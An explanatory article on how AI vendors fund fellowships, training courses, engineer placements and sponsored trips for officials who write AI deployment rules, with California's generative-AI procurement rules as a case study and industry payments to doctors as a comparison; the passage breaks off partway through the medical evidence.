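# How AI company funding of public officials shapes the rules for AI deployment

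## Who writes the rules for AI, and why outsiders pay to train them

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) pay for some of the training, travel and staffing of the public officials who write the rules for it. Some of the money goes directly from the company, or vendor, to an official's trip or course, and some goes through an intermediary, meaning a nonprofit, university or association that runs the programme. The officials include legislators and their staff, civil servants, regulators and judges, as well as fellows, who work temporarily in a government office while an outside organisation pays them.

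These people write deployment rules, meaning the laws, regulations, purchasing terms and agency policies on how AI may be sold, bought and used. Critics distrust the arrangement because vendors gain or lose money depending on these rules. Defenders answer that governments have too few people who understand the technology, and that officials have to learn it from somebody. Both points can be true. Whether the money changes what officials decide and, if it does, whether anything short of refusing it can prevent that are then largely empirical questions.

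### One rule, from order to enforcement

California's terms for buying generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) are convenient to study because the state has published documents from every step. The state also moved early. The Press Democrat's *If California government wants to use AI* reports that Grant Fergusson, a fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, found only about half a dozen states with policies on automated decision systems, and more than $700 million in AI contracts with state agencies across the country.

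The rule got onto the agenda on 6 September 2023, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order. At this stage the governor and his advisers decide that there will be a rule, roughly what it will cover, and which departments will write it. Newsom gave the job to the Government Operations Agency, the Department of General Services (which oversees state purchasing), the Department of Technology and the state's cybersecurity centre.

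Civil servants then took over the drafting. The State of California (2024) published the first guidelines in March 2024 under the names of four departments: Technology, General Services, Human Resources, and the Office of Data and Innovation. Much of the drafters' power lay in how they defined terms. They distinguished "intentional" purchases, where a department sets out to buy generative AI, from "incidental" ones, where the AI arrives inside another product, and attached more duties to intentional purchases. They also conceded that many state bodies might be "in the early stages of building internal capacity and knowledge", and required training for executives and purchasing teams.

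By July 2024 the guidelines had become strict requirements. The California Department of General Services, in *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2024), required bidders to report on a standard form any generative AI that their product or service included or made available, even if it came from a subcontractor. Bidders who did not submit the form would be disqualified. After signing, contractors still had to report newly added AI, and the state could order them to stop using it or could end the contract.

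Vendors openly took part in the next step, consultation. In November 2024 the California Department of General Services sent draft clauses to the state's purchasing and technology staff, small-business advocates and technology vendors (*Generative Artificial Intelligence Contract Language*, 2024). Vendors had a month to comment in writing and could join a one-hour online forum. The drafts covered matters that cost vendors money, including ownership of training data, contractors' use of state data, and security requirements (Noone, *DGS Alerts Tech Vendors to New GenAI Rules in State Contracts*).

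Two months after the comment period closed, California narrowed bidders' duty to report generative AI. The California Department of General Services' *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025) retired the reporting form and changed the wording that bidders see. Under the department's *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), a bidder has to report generative AI only if the AI is part of what the state will receive, or if the bidder will use it in work that "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. Failure to report now "may" lead to disqualification, where the earlier wording was "will". The department gave no reason in its bulletin and credited no vendor's comment. The timing could mean that vendors got what they asked for, but a simpler explanation fits as well, which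 is that purchasing staff had been collecting a form for almost everything they bought.

The exemptions are in another document, the *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* in California's State Administrative Manual. Under it, an impact is material if it is significant enough that it would reasonably influence a decision. The examples are using AI to write source code, to examine non-public data, or to draft reports that no human reviews. Departments must assess the risk of an AI purchase before they award the contract, and must consult the Department of Technology if the risk is moderate or high. Some purchases are exempt from the assessment. Most of these are harmless, such as desks, mops and surplus property, but they also include software subscriptions that give access to online news, training and publications, which the July 2024 bulletin had expressly kept subject to the procedures.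 The last exemption covers any other use that the Department of Technology determines to be low risk. A vendor who cares about the rule therefore has reason to care who makes that determination, what that person has learned about AI, and from whom.

Staff far down the hierarchy enforce the rules. *Chapter 2300* of the California Department of General Services' contracting manual requires buyers to get confirmation from their department's chief information officer before going ahead with an AI purchase. After the award, contract managers must watch for fabricated content, bias and AI that the contractor never reported. Since bidders now judge for themselves whether their use of AI is material, much depends on whether contract managers can recognise unreported tools. The manual requires AI training for each department's designated purchasing contacts but only encourages it for other staff involved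 in buying.

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March 2026, Newsom gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He promised to "use every tool we have" to make companies protect people's rights, according to the California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). In the same order, he told the departments to expand staff training on AI by "leveraging partnerships with industry and nonprofit partners", but he named no partners and set no terms on who would pay. The state has therefore told the officials who will hold vendors to stricter terms to learn about AI partly with the industry's help.

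The General Services Administration, the federal government's buying agency, has held a similar consultation on an AI clause for its own contracts. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, thanked the agency for taking more time and more comments, but still called the draft "overly broad" and likely to discourage contractors from using AI. Anyone can read and answer that argument, whereas influence through a course or a fellow's salary leaves no such text to respond to.

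### Conflict of interest, and what it is not

This worry is usually called a conflict of interest, and the standard definition comes from medicine. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, defined it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions concerning a primary one. In the passage quoted on Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* page, the primary interests are the integrity of research, the welfare of patients and the quality of medical education. The secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues.

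For an official, the primary interest is the public's interest in a sound rule. A secondary interest might be a salary that a vendor helps to pay, a hoped-for job in the industry, or goodwill toward whoever paid for a week of training. The definition is based on circumstances and risk, so an official can have a conflict of interest and still decide well, and pointing out the conflict is not an accusation. The fellows in a funded programme may well be honest, as its defenders often say, but their honesty does not determine whether they have a conflict.

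Conflicts of interest are easily confused with bribery, lobbying and campaign donations, any of which can create a conflict, but a conflict can also arise without them. Bribery is the crime of giving an official a benefit in return for an official act. Lobbying is persuasion on behalf of a client, and the official knows whom the lobbyist represents. Campaign donations help candidates win office, so they never reach the civil servants who draft most purchasing terms. A fellowship, course or sponsored trip can create a conflict without a bargain, and the benefit goes to the official who does the work, as pay, knowledge or hospitality.

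Lobbying is the easiest of these to count and gives an idea of how much AI vendors care about the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found in *Generative Influence* that 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported work on AI issues at least once in 2025. Their count includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and many of the 3,570 lobby mostly on other issues.

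### Why offices take the money

As legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, Travis Moore had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he took them to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Moore recounts this in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). The experience led him to found TechCongress, which has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016.

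Moore and others trace the shortage largely to 1995, when Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose in-house experts studied technical questions for members. Tight staff budgets have made it worse. By Moore's estimate, roughly two in three TechCongress fellows hope to keep working in Congress after their fellowship, and slightly fewer than one in three manage it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden called congressional offices "woefully underfunded and understaffed", especially on technology, and said more money for permanent experts would reduce the need for fellows.

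Demand then jumped in 2023, as Congress took up AI legislation and looked for people who could explain the subject. New fellowships appeared quickly, including one, partly funded by AI vendors, that went from idea to launch in two months. Executive agencies also lack expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites earlier legal scholarship on regulators who lack the authority, expertise and resources to deal with emerging technologies, and so turn to experts in the industry they regulate. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should write fewer technology-specific rules and leave more to the courts' general principles. One can reject that conclusion and still accept the paper's account of regulators, which matches what California's drafters wrote about their own departments.

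Moore argues that outside fellows help an office resist the industry, and told Bordelon that their knowledge of technology makes them "firmer checks on special interests". This is plausible, because a staff member who knows how a system works can tell when a lobbyist exaggerates the cost of a safeguard. An office without such a person has to take the lobbyist's word or call a rival company, as Moore did. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who helped set up one of the 2023 fellowships, made a different case, saying that good policy at the leading edge requires talking to the people who do the work.

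Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, considers fellows a poor substitute for permanent staff. They typically leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. "You get what you pay for," he said. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, thought fellowships were a valuable stopgap while Congress will not pay for its own experts. But he called the reliance on them "suboptimal", especially when companies fund fellows who work on matters in which those companies have a clear interest.

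Moore and Kosar disagree less than they seem to. Moore's point is about the knowledge fellows bring and Kosar's is about how long an office keeps it, so an office could gain from a fellow for a year and still be no better off after five. Neither point settles whether it matters who pays. Moore's own organisation began with money from a technology billionaire and later gave up corporate funding, so his argument supports outside fellows in general but gives little support to fellows funded by vendors. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, objected to vendor funding by comparing it with banking, saying most people would be concerned if large banks were funding staff who worked on the Banking Committee. All of this is testimony, much of it from people who run, fund or campaign against such programmes, and none of them offered measurements.

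### Why medicine is the comparison

The effect of outside-funded training on the rules would be hard to measure from rule-writing alone. In California, four departments drafted the guidelines, vendors commented, and the resulting duty was narrower. The published documents do not show who proposed the words "materially impacts", what training that person had, or who paid for it. Even a complete record would cover only one rule, with no comparison case in which California officials had taken no outside help.

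Medicine has the same arrangement and much better records. Drug companies buy doctors meals, pay for their travel and speeches, and support the courses they take after they qualify. In 2009, as Steinbrook's *Controlling Conflict of Interest* noted, Congress was considering a searchable public website of industry payments to physicians. It passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act the next year, and the resulting database, Open Payments, lists payments to doctors by name, date, amount and company. Insurers, including the federal Medicare programme, record what each doctor prescribes, so a researcher can check whether doctors who accepted a lunch from a company went on to prescribe more of its drug than similar doctors who did not. There are hundreds of thousands of doctors to compare, and each makes the same kind of decision many times a year. Often their choices can also be judged against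 a standard, such as a cheaper generic drug that works as well.

To get from there to AI rules takes a chain of five claims:

1. Payments from industry change what doctors decide.
2. Sponsored education changes it too, even where the sponsor pays for teaching and gives the doctor no cash.
3. The causes are general features of how people respond to gifts, relationships and selective information, and are not peculiar to medicine.
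4. Those causes also operate where officials write rules, in spite of the differences between a prescription and a regulation.
5. Safeguards such as disclosure, recusal and limits on a funder's control reduce the effect.

The evidence for the first two can be strong while the fourth stays doubtful. The medical findings would then justify caution about AI money but wouldn't measure its influence. The fifth is separate from the others. A real effect would be a reason for public funding if no safeguard reduced it, but a cheap safeguard that removed it would leave room for Moore's fellows, whoever paid for them.

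## How AI company money reaches officials

AI companies fund salaries for fellows, training courses, engineers posted to government departments, and trips for officials. Spending per official varies widely. Google's charitable arm gave $5 million to a training programme that aims to reach a million public servants, or about $5 each. A nonprofit partly funded by Google and Amazon spent $1,686 per person to take three House staff members to Los Angeles for three days. One of them was a committee lawyer who works on AI regulation.

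### Fellowships

According to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, the legal basis for most of these posts is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or in federal agencies.

The fellowship with the most direct funding from AI vendors began over dinner in July 2023, when Craig Mundie proposed it to Sudip Parikh, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, was still advising Microsoft's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. The AAAS is a scientific society that has placed scientists in government for about 50 years. Its next class of fellows would not start until September 2024, and Mundie warned that until then Congress would have no specialists to advise it on AI. Parikh agreed, and Mundie wrote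 to friends, many of whom ran AI companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia all contributed.

The five companies provided about 35% of the new programme's funding, AAAS told Bordelon. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including a "small amount" from Mundie himself. AAAS's regular programme, which had more than 270 fellows that year, is funded mostly by the federal government and foundations, and received nothing from the five companies in 2023. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI's spokesperson also said he had not acted for the company.

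AAAS hired quickly. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had spent nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, interviewed with a panel on 15 August, received an offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August (Wagstaff 2026, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*). The six fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and to Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Heinrich and Rounds were two of the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation. One fellow had worked at Google and another at Microsoft and Meta.

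By Wagstaff's account, the fellow's job in Kelly's office included technical analysis of other people's AI bills, suggesting new ones, meeting with companies, constituents and agencies, and teaching colleagues to use AI. One of those suggestions became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and Rounds introduced in July 2024 and which returned in the next Congress combined with another AI education bill. It would have the Commerce Department write a national AI literacy strategy and run a public campaign about privacy, deception, and what AI can and cannot do. The bill puts no duties on vendors, but this is weak evidence of company influence, because Wagstaff counted no federal law regulating AI from that whole Congress, and nearly everything that passed lacked such duties, whoever had worked on it.

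The AAAS programme is still running. Wood (2025), writing for the University of Texas at San Antonio, reports that AAAS chose six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates for the year from September 2025, and that one of them, Guenevere Chen, joined Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. Chen's interviewers included corporate chief technology officers and chief information officers. In 2023 the companies funding the programme said they had no part in selection, but Wood does not say which companies the interviewers came from or whether any of those companies gave money. AAAS has since renamed the group the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and opened applications for 2026–27, with an invitation to nominate people from industry, according to Vanderbilt's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). Neither Wood nor Vanderbilt names the current funders, so the 35% figure describes only 2023, and the companies'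 share may since have changed or ended.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit associated with the caucus of Black members of Congress, was more open about its donors. One of its two technology fellows in 2023 worked with Representative Barbara Lee and was "presented by" Google. The other worked with Representative Bennie Thompson and was "presented by" Facebook. Zach Graves, who had called fellowships a useful stopgap, objected to these "corporate NASCAR-style logos", which he thought were probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical. The branding does show where the money came from, which readers can't learn about AAAS's latest cohort. It is unclear whether the foundation still runs the two fellowships or still has those sponsors.

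### Horizon and its philanthropic funder

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is harder to classify as a channel for AI company money, because its main backer sells no AI. Open Philanthropy, a charity financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that by October 2023 Horizon had fellows in the offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Blumenthal had just announced a plan to license AI companies, and the fellow in his office had come straight from OpenAI.

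Critics saw Horizon as a channel for the industry partly because its funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. One of the charity's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Critics also objected to the policies they expected to result. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that a preoccupation with future catastrophes would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it.

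Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the 2017 grant supported safety work and bought no stake in OpenAI. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals, which other experts disputed. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while an Anthropic co-founder had publicly opposed it as "picking winners". A fellow who argued for licensing in 2023 would have pleased OpenAI and annoyed Anthropic, so critics who say Horizon served "the industry" need to specify which companies they mean.

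Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Yet in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had offered to consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The wording, which later disappeared from Horizon's site, suggests that the funder cared about its fellows' outlook at the start. A philanthropy with strong views may well shape policy as much as a company does, but its motive is different. That difference matters here because the medical evidence is about sellers paying the people who choose their products. Lazzaro did not address it when discussing the episode alongside Amazon's and Apple's lobbying budgets.

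Some of the fellows had little to do with AI rules. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes several AI research provisions, and later took a permanent job with the committee.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November of that year. Moskovitz no longer stands to gain personally if Anthropic does well, but the charity does. It is unclear what share of Horizon's budget still comes from the charity. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon was independent of Open Philanthropy but did not answer when Politico asked for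 the share.

The dispute continued after the first fellows left. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration "from the inside", and named Moskovitz. The Examiner's example is Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House while on leave from Georgetown University. Buchanan was not a Horizon fellow, and his case shows that outsiders do not always pay for appointments under the 1970 law. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. The objection was that his research centre at Georgetown had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and that he then helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House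 staff". The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. If so, the money did not change Buchanan's views, but it may have helped put someone who held them in a position to get the job.

### Training in using AI and in governing it

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, has paid for training for officials on a larger scale than any fellowship. It gave $10 million to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit that trains federal managers, $5 million to InnovateUS, which teaches state and local government workers, and $5 million to Apolitical, an online learning network for public servants worldwide. Google.org picked the organisations and the subject, and the recipients run the courses.

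Apolitical's Government AI Campus is the largest of the three programmes. Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation funded a pilot that reached 13,000 people. Apolitical said Google's grant would then pay for five more courses, translations, and briefings for senior decision-makers. It has since reported training 500,000 officials in 163 countries and aims to reach one million by the end of 2026. Rwanda made the main course compulsory for its entire public service, and the United Arab Emirates also mandated it.

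Those numbers overstate how many rule-makers the money has reached. Rwanda and India together account for about three-fifths of the 500,000, and at least 76% of the Rwandans are frontline workers, who deal with the public and seldom write rules. Apolitical judges its success by whether people feel more confident with AI tools (75% do), and says more confident people use the tools more. Companies that sell the tools want heavier use, and governments may want it too.

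The InnovateUS grant is meant to reach more than 100,000 workers in over 30 states, at no more than $50 each. InnovateUS writes its own AI course for government staff, but Dahut (2024) explains in *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce* that the curriculum also includes access to Google's own Career Certificates. Karen Dahut runs Google Public Sector, the division that sells to governments, and announced the grants at that division's summit. InnovateUS's founder, Beth Simone Noveck, was also New Jersey's chief AI strategist, so the money went to an intermediary founded by an official with a say in that state's AI policy.

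The Partnership's programme comes closer to rule-making. The Partnership for Public Service said its Center for Federal AI, due to open in March 2025, would serve the government as it "evaluates, integrates and regulates AI". The center offers a leadership programme and internships, and says it will teach federal leaders to evaluate claims about AI and judge proposed uses. A purchasing officer with these skills is harder to sell to. The skills themselves don't favour Google, but the examples used to teach them might, and the Partnership chooses those examples.

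Distinguishing lessons in using AI from lessons in governing it helps in judging how much a course matters, although officials often do both. A clerk who learns to summarise letters with a chatbot writes no rules. Contract managers who have to spot unreported AI under California's purchasing rules are applying a deployment rule, and their idea of normal use will come partly from their training. A vendor could profit from either kind of course, through extra customers or friendlier rules, but only lessons in governing AI raise the same issue as fellowships.

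On 7 January 2026, OpenAI Academy, the company's training arm, gave Mississippi legislators a hands-on session in the state Capitol. Future Caucus (2026), the network of younger lawmakers whose Mississippi chapter convened it, says the session covered both responsible use of the tools and how lawmakers might help set standards for adopting and governing them. OpenAI wrote the lesson itself, with its product's name attached, and taught it to the people who will vote on the company's obligations. Future Caucus does not say whether money changed hands, and a single session is minor compared with a year's salary.

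Stanford University's Congressional Boot Camp on AI, which is mostly about governing, brings House and Senate staff to California for three days each August. It had 24 attendees in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*. In 2025 Stanford declared itself the "sole sponsor" in papers attached to the Clerk of the House's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025). It estimated about $1,900 per House participant for flights, hotel and meals, and $200 for ground transport. No vendor appears as a funder of the trip, but the declaration does not cover who supports the university institute behind the camp.

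Companies did supply some of the speakers at the 2025 programme. An hour-long panel featured two founders and the heads of AI policy at Google and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke at a keynote dinner the same evening. Stanford academics taught most of the rest, including a session on regulation. One participant, from the House minority leader's office, said she went to help members' offices use AI in their daily work, so even a course on governing AI may attract people who want help using it.

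Stanford ran the camp again on 10–12 August 2026, with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the keynote dinner. Raji, the critic of Horizon, spoke in the session on governance. Some of the academic speakers also hold industry positions, which gives them a stake in the rules they discuss with staff. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the university's former president John Hennessy as chairman of Google's parent company and Stanford AI professor Fei-Fei Li as chief executive of an AI start-up.

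### Engineers inside departments

Meta has paid for AI experts to build tools for the UK government. Kaplan, in *Meta Backs $1 Million Initiative to Get UK's Best AI Talent*, says the company gave $1 million for an Open Source AI Fellowship run by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research body. The institute was to place the experts in government departments for twelve months from January 2026. They were to work with models that anyone can download and adapt, including Meta's Llama. Proposed projects included translation for national security work, faster planning approvals, and additions to "Humphrey", a set of AI tools for civil servants. The government owns what the fellows build.

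These fellows write software and have no formal part in writing rules, but the software can influence purchasing decisions early. A department that has built its translation tool on Llama has a reason to keep using open models and to write its next contract accordingly. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, promoted the scheme as a way to avoid being tied to "closed AI model providers", meaning Meta's competitors. A week earlier, Meta had launched a report with the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, which argued that the government should treat open-source AI as a genuine option. The advice may be good, since open models let a department keep sensitive data to itself. The fellows were also free to build on other companies' models. The placements are due to finish around the end of 2026, and it is not yet known whether they have changed any department's choice of supplier.

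### Sponsored travel

Sponsored trips put officials in closer contact with vendors than any other channel, because officials go on them to learn about the companies themselves. House staff need permission from the Ethics Committee before they go, and afterwards must file the sponsor's form, the costs and the agenda with the Clerk of the House. Readers can check press accounts against these filings, which the sponsors and travellers sign.

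Sludge's *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (2025) reports that staff from both chambers of Congress went on sponsored trips during the August 2025 recess that included Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX, and that watchdog groups were usually missing from the programmes. Companies also invite state lawmakers to events, such as Google's 2025 summit for state legislators.

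The Innovative Future Collective runs many of the federal trips. Two Democratic fundraising consultants, Ashley Kennedy and Tonya Fulkerson, founded it in December 2024, and it has since taken congressional staff to San Francisco, New York, Los Angeles and London. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) found that 12 of the 15 people on its advisory committee were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six of them had lobbied for AI companies, including OpenAI. The Collective does not publish its donors, but *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Google and Amazon list it among the groups they fund. The Collective says it "does not engage in advocacy".

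The Collective invited 28 people on a trip to San Francisco in June 2025, according to the Clerk of the House's *House Invitee List*. They included aides to the Republican and Democratic leaders in the House, the chief counsel of a Senate committee, a White House aide and three officials of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The reason listed for each invitation was that the person's official duties "encompass AI topics". The agenda included a lecture by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 90 minutes at Anthropic's headquarters, and lodging was at the Ritz-Carlton for $389 a night.

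The trip also included two hours at a public hospital, a morning at a Stanford laboratory and a dinner with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Moore and Sludge are fair overall in describing the trips as company tours, but at least one evening went to a speaker who wants tighter control of the technology. Critics may disagree about whether Hendrycks provides balance, since Raji's complaint about Horizon was that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI systems already cause.

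The sponsor's form for a February 2026 trip to Los Angeles listed three House staff, including a counsel on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In his filing with the Clerk of the House (2026), he wrote that he worked "on issues related to artificial intelligence regulation" and was going for exposure to important uses of AI. The group visited a drone maker, Disney, Universal and the data company Snowflake, and saw a virtual-reality demonstration. The Collective's director of Programming and Sponsor Engagement briefed them over breakfast. The hosts did not all want the same thing from Congress. Disney's session was to include the protection of creators' rights, an issue on which film studios and AI developers often oppose each other.

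The trip that has drawn the most suspicion was to Austin, Texas, in May 2026. The ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, took a dozen congressional aides there for tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. It would bar states from passing new AI regulations for three years, a ban the association and its members had lobbied for. The association praised the draft, while a lawyer at Public Citizen, a consumer group, said it took away states'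 power to respond to real harms.

The draft came a week after the staff returned, though Shaw puts the gap at four days. The traveller's form (Clerk of the House, 2026) and the sponsor's papers (Clerk of the House, 2026) both give the trip dates as 26 to 28 May.

The filings and Shaw's reporting show that companies with a position on the bill spent up to three days with people who would work on it, just before it became public. The timing does not show that the trip caused anything in the bill. Drafters probably could not have written 269 pages in a week, and the industry held its position on state laws long before the Austin trip. The draft would also require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, whereas the association had lobbied for voluntary standards. The expected bill could instead have prompted the trip, since a trade association that knows a bill is coming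 has every reason to invite the staff who will handle it. Aides who had no part in the draft may still have influenced members' decisions about whether to support it.

### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who pays | Who runs it and picks people | What recipients work on | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS AI fellows | In 2023, about 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia; rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals | AAAS | AI and other bills in congressional offices | Recruited for 2026–27; current funders unclear |
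| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation fellows | Google and Facebook, as named sponsors in 2023 | The foundation | Technology policy in two House offices | Unclear since 2023 |
| Horizon fellows | Mainly Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, at the start | Horizon | AI and biosecurity in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Funder's current share unclear |
| Government AI Campus | Google.org ($5 million), Rockefeller Foundation | Apolitical | Mostly using AI; some governing | Aims for one million trained by end of 2026 |
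| Center for Federal AI | Google.org ($10 million) | Partnership for Public Service | Evaluating, buying and using AI in federal agencies | Due to open March 2025 |
| InnovateUS courses | Google.org ($5 million) | InnovateUS | Using AI in state and local government | Grant announced October 2024; progress since unclear |
| OpenAI Academy session | Not stated | Future Caucus convened; OpenAI taught | State legislation in Mississippi | Held January 2026 |
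| Stanford boot camp | Stanford, as declared sole sponsor in 2025 | Stanford | Congressional oversight of AI | Ran again August 2026 |
| Open Source AI Fellowship | Meta ($1 million) | Alan Turing Institute | Software for UK departments | Twelve months from January 2026 |
| Innovative Future Collective trips | Undisclosed donors; Google and Amazon list it | The Collective | AI bills, oversight and enforcement | Active in 2026 |
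| ITI Institute trip | ITI Institute | ITI Institute | Federal AI legislation | Austin, May 2026 |

### The charge and the companies' reply

Critics say vendors are paying for the people who will regulate them. Tim Stretton, who had compared vendor-funded staff to staff funded by banks, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and wanted fellows kept away from issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, objected more broadly that technology firms have long used their money to gain an unfair advantage.

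Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI said in 2023 that they did not choose or train the fellows in the AAAS programme, or choose the offices where they worked. AAAS confirmed that no company could influence the fellows' selection or placement. Google and Meta also said they did not choose the Black Caucus Foundation's fellows or their offices. Google, IBM and OpenAI said they gave money to help Congress understand the technology.

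For fellowships this is a substantial answer, and nobody has produced evidence that a company picked a fellow, but it leaves out earlier choices. By the time AAAS interviewed anyone in 2023, Mundie had proposed the subject, the institution and the time of year, and the companies had decided to fund this programme, though they did not fund AAAS's general fellowships that year. Whether AAAS's selection rules keep donors at enough distance is a question about firewalls.

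The reply applies less well to the other channels. Google.org did not choose who takes InnovateUS's courses, but the offer includes Google's own certificates. OpenAI wrote the Mississippi lesson. On the trips, company executives give the talks and their offices are the venues, so the Collective has to defend them as educational instead.

In 2023, Senate offices responded to critics by defending their senators' independence, which the critics had not disputed. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, then chair of the Banking Committee, said nobody should doubt that the senator would stand up to industry, and an aide to Wyden said the senator set the direction of the office's technology work. But a staff member who reads a bill first, explains it and suggests changes has influence even when the senator makes every final decision.

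## What industry payments do to doctors' prescribing

When people raised concerns about vendor-funded fellows, Senate offices vouched for their senators' independence, but nobody could check that claim against a record of decisions. Researchers can make that check for doctors by linking Open Payments to prescribing records from Part D, Medicare's drug programme for elderly and disabled people.

Companies had to start recording payments for the database in August 2013. They report any payment above about $10, and smaller ones once a doctor's total for the year passes about $100. Each entry gives the doctor, the amount, the kind of payment and usually the drug discussed. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020) explains that when a sales representative brings lunch for a whole office, the company divides the cost among everyone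 who ate and reports the doctor's portion. The database omits free drug samples, which were worth an estimated $5.7 billion in 2012, and visits where the representative brought nothing, so a doctor with no entries may still have had plenty of contact with the company.

*Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) linked the two databases for 2013. It matched doctors by name and postcode because the law forbids federal agencies to release the identification numbers that would have made the link exact. Of 725,169 doctors with Medicare prescriptions, 341,644 (47.1%) had received something from a company in the second half of the year. The median amount these doctors received was $138, but a few took very large sums, which raised the mean to $1,750.

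### Paid doctors prescribe more

Perlis and Perlis then compared paid and unpaid doctors within 12 specialties, adjusting for sex, region and size of practice. In every specialty, the paid doctors' prescriptions cost more per patient. The gap between the highest-paid fifth and the unpaid ranged from $27 per patient among general surgeons to $2,931 among neurologists. Costs rose with the size of the payments, a pattern medical researchers call dose-response. Paid doctors also generally prescribed brand-name drugs more often, although paid general surgeons prescribed them less often.

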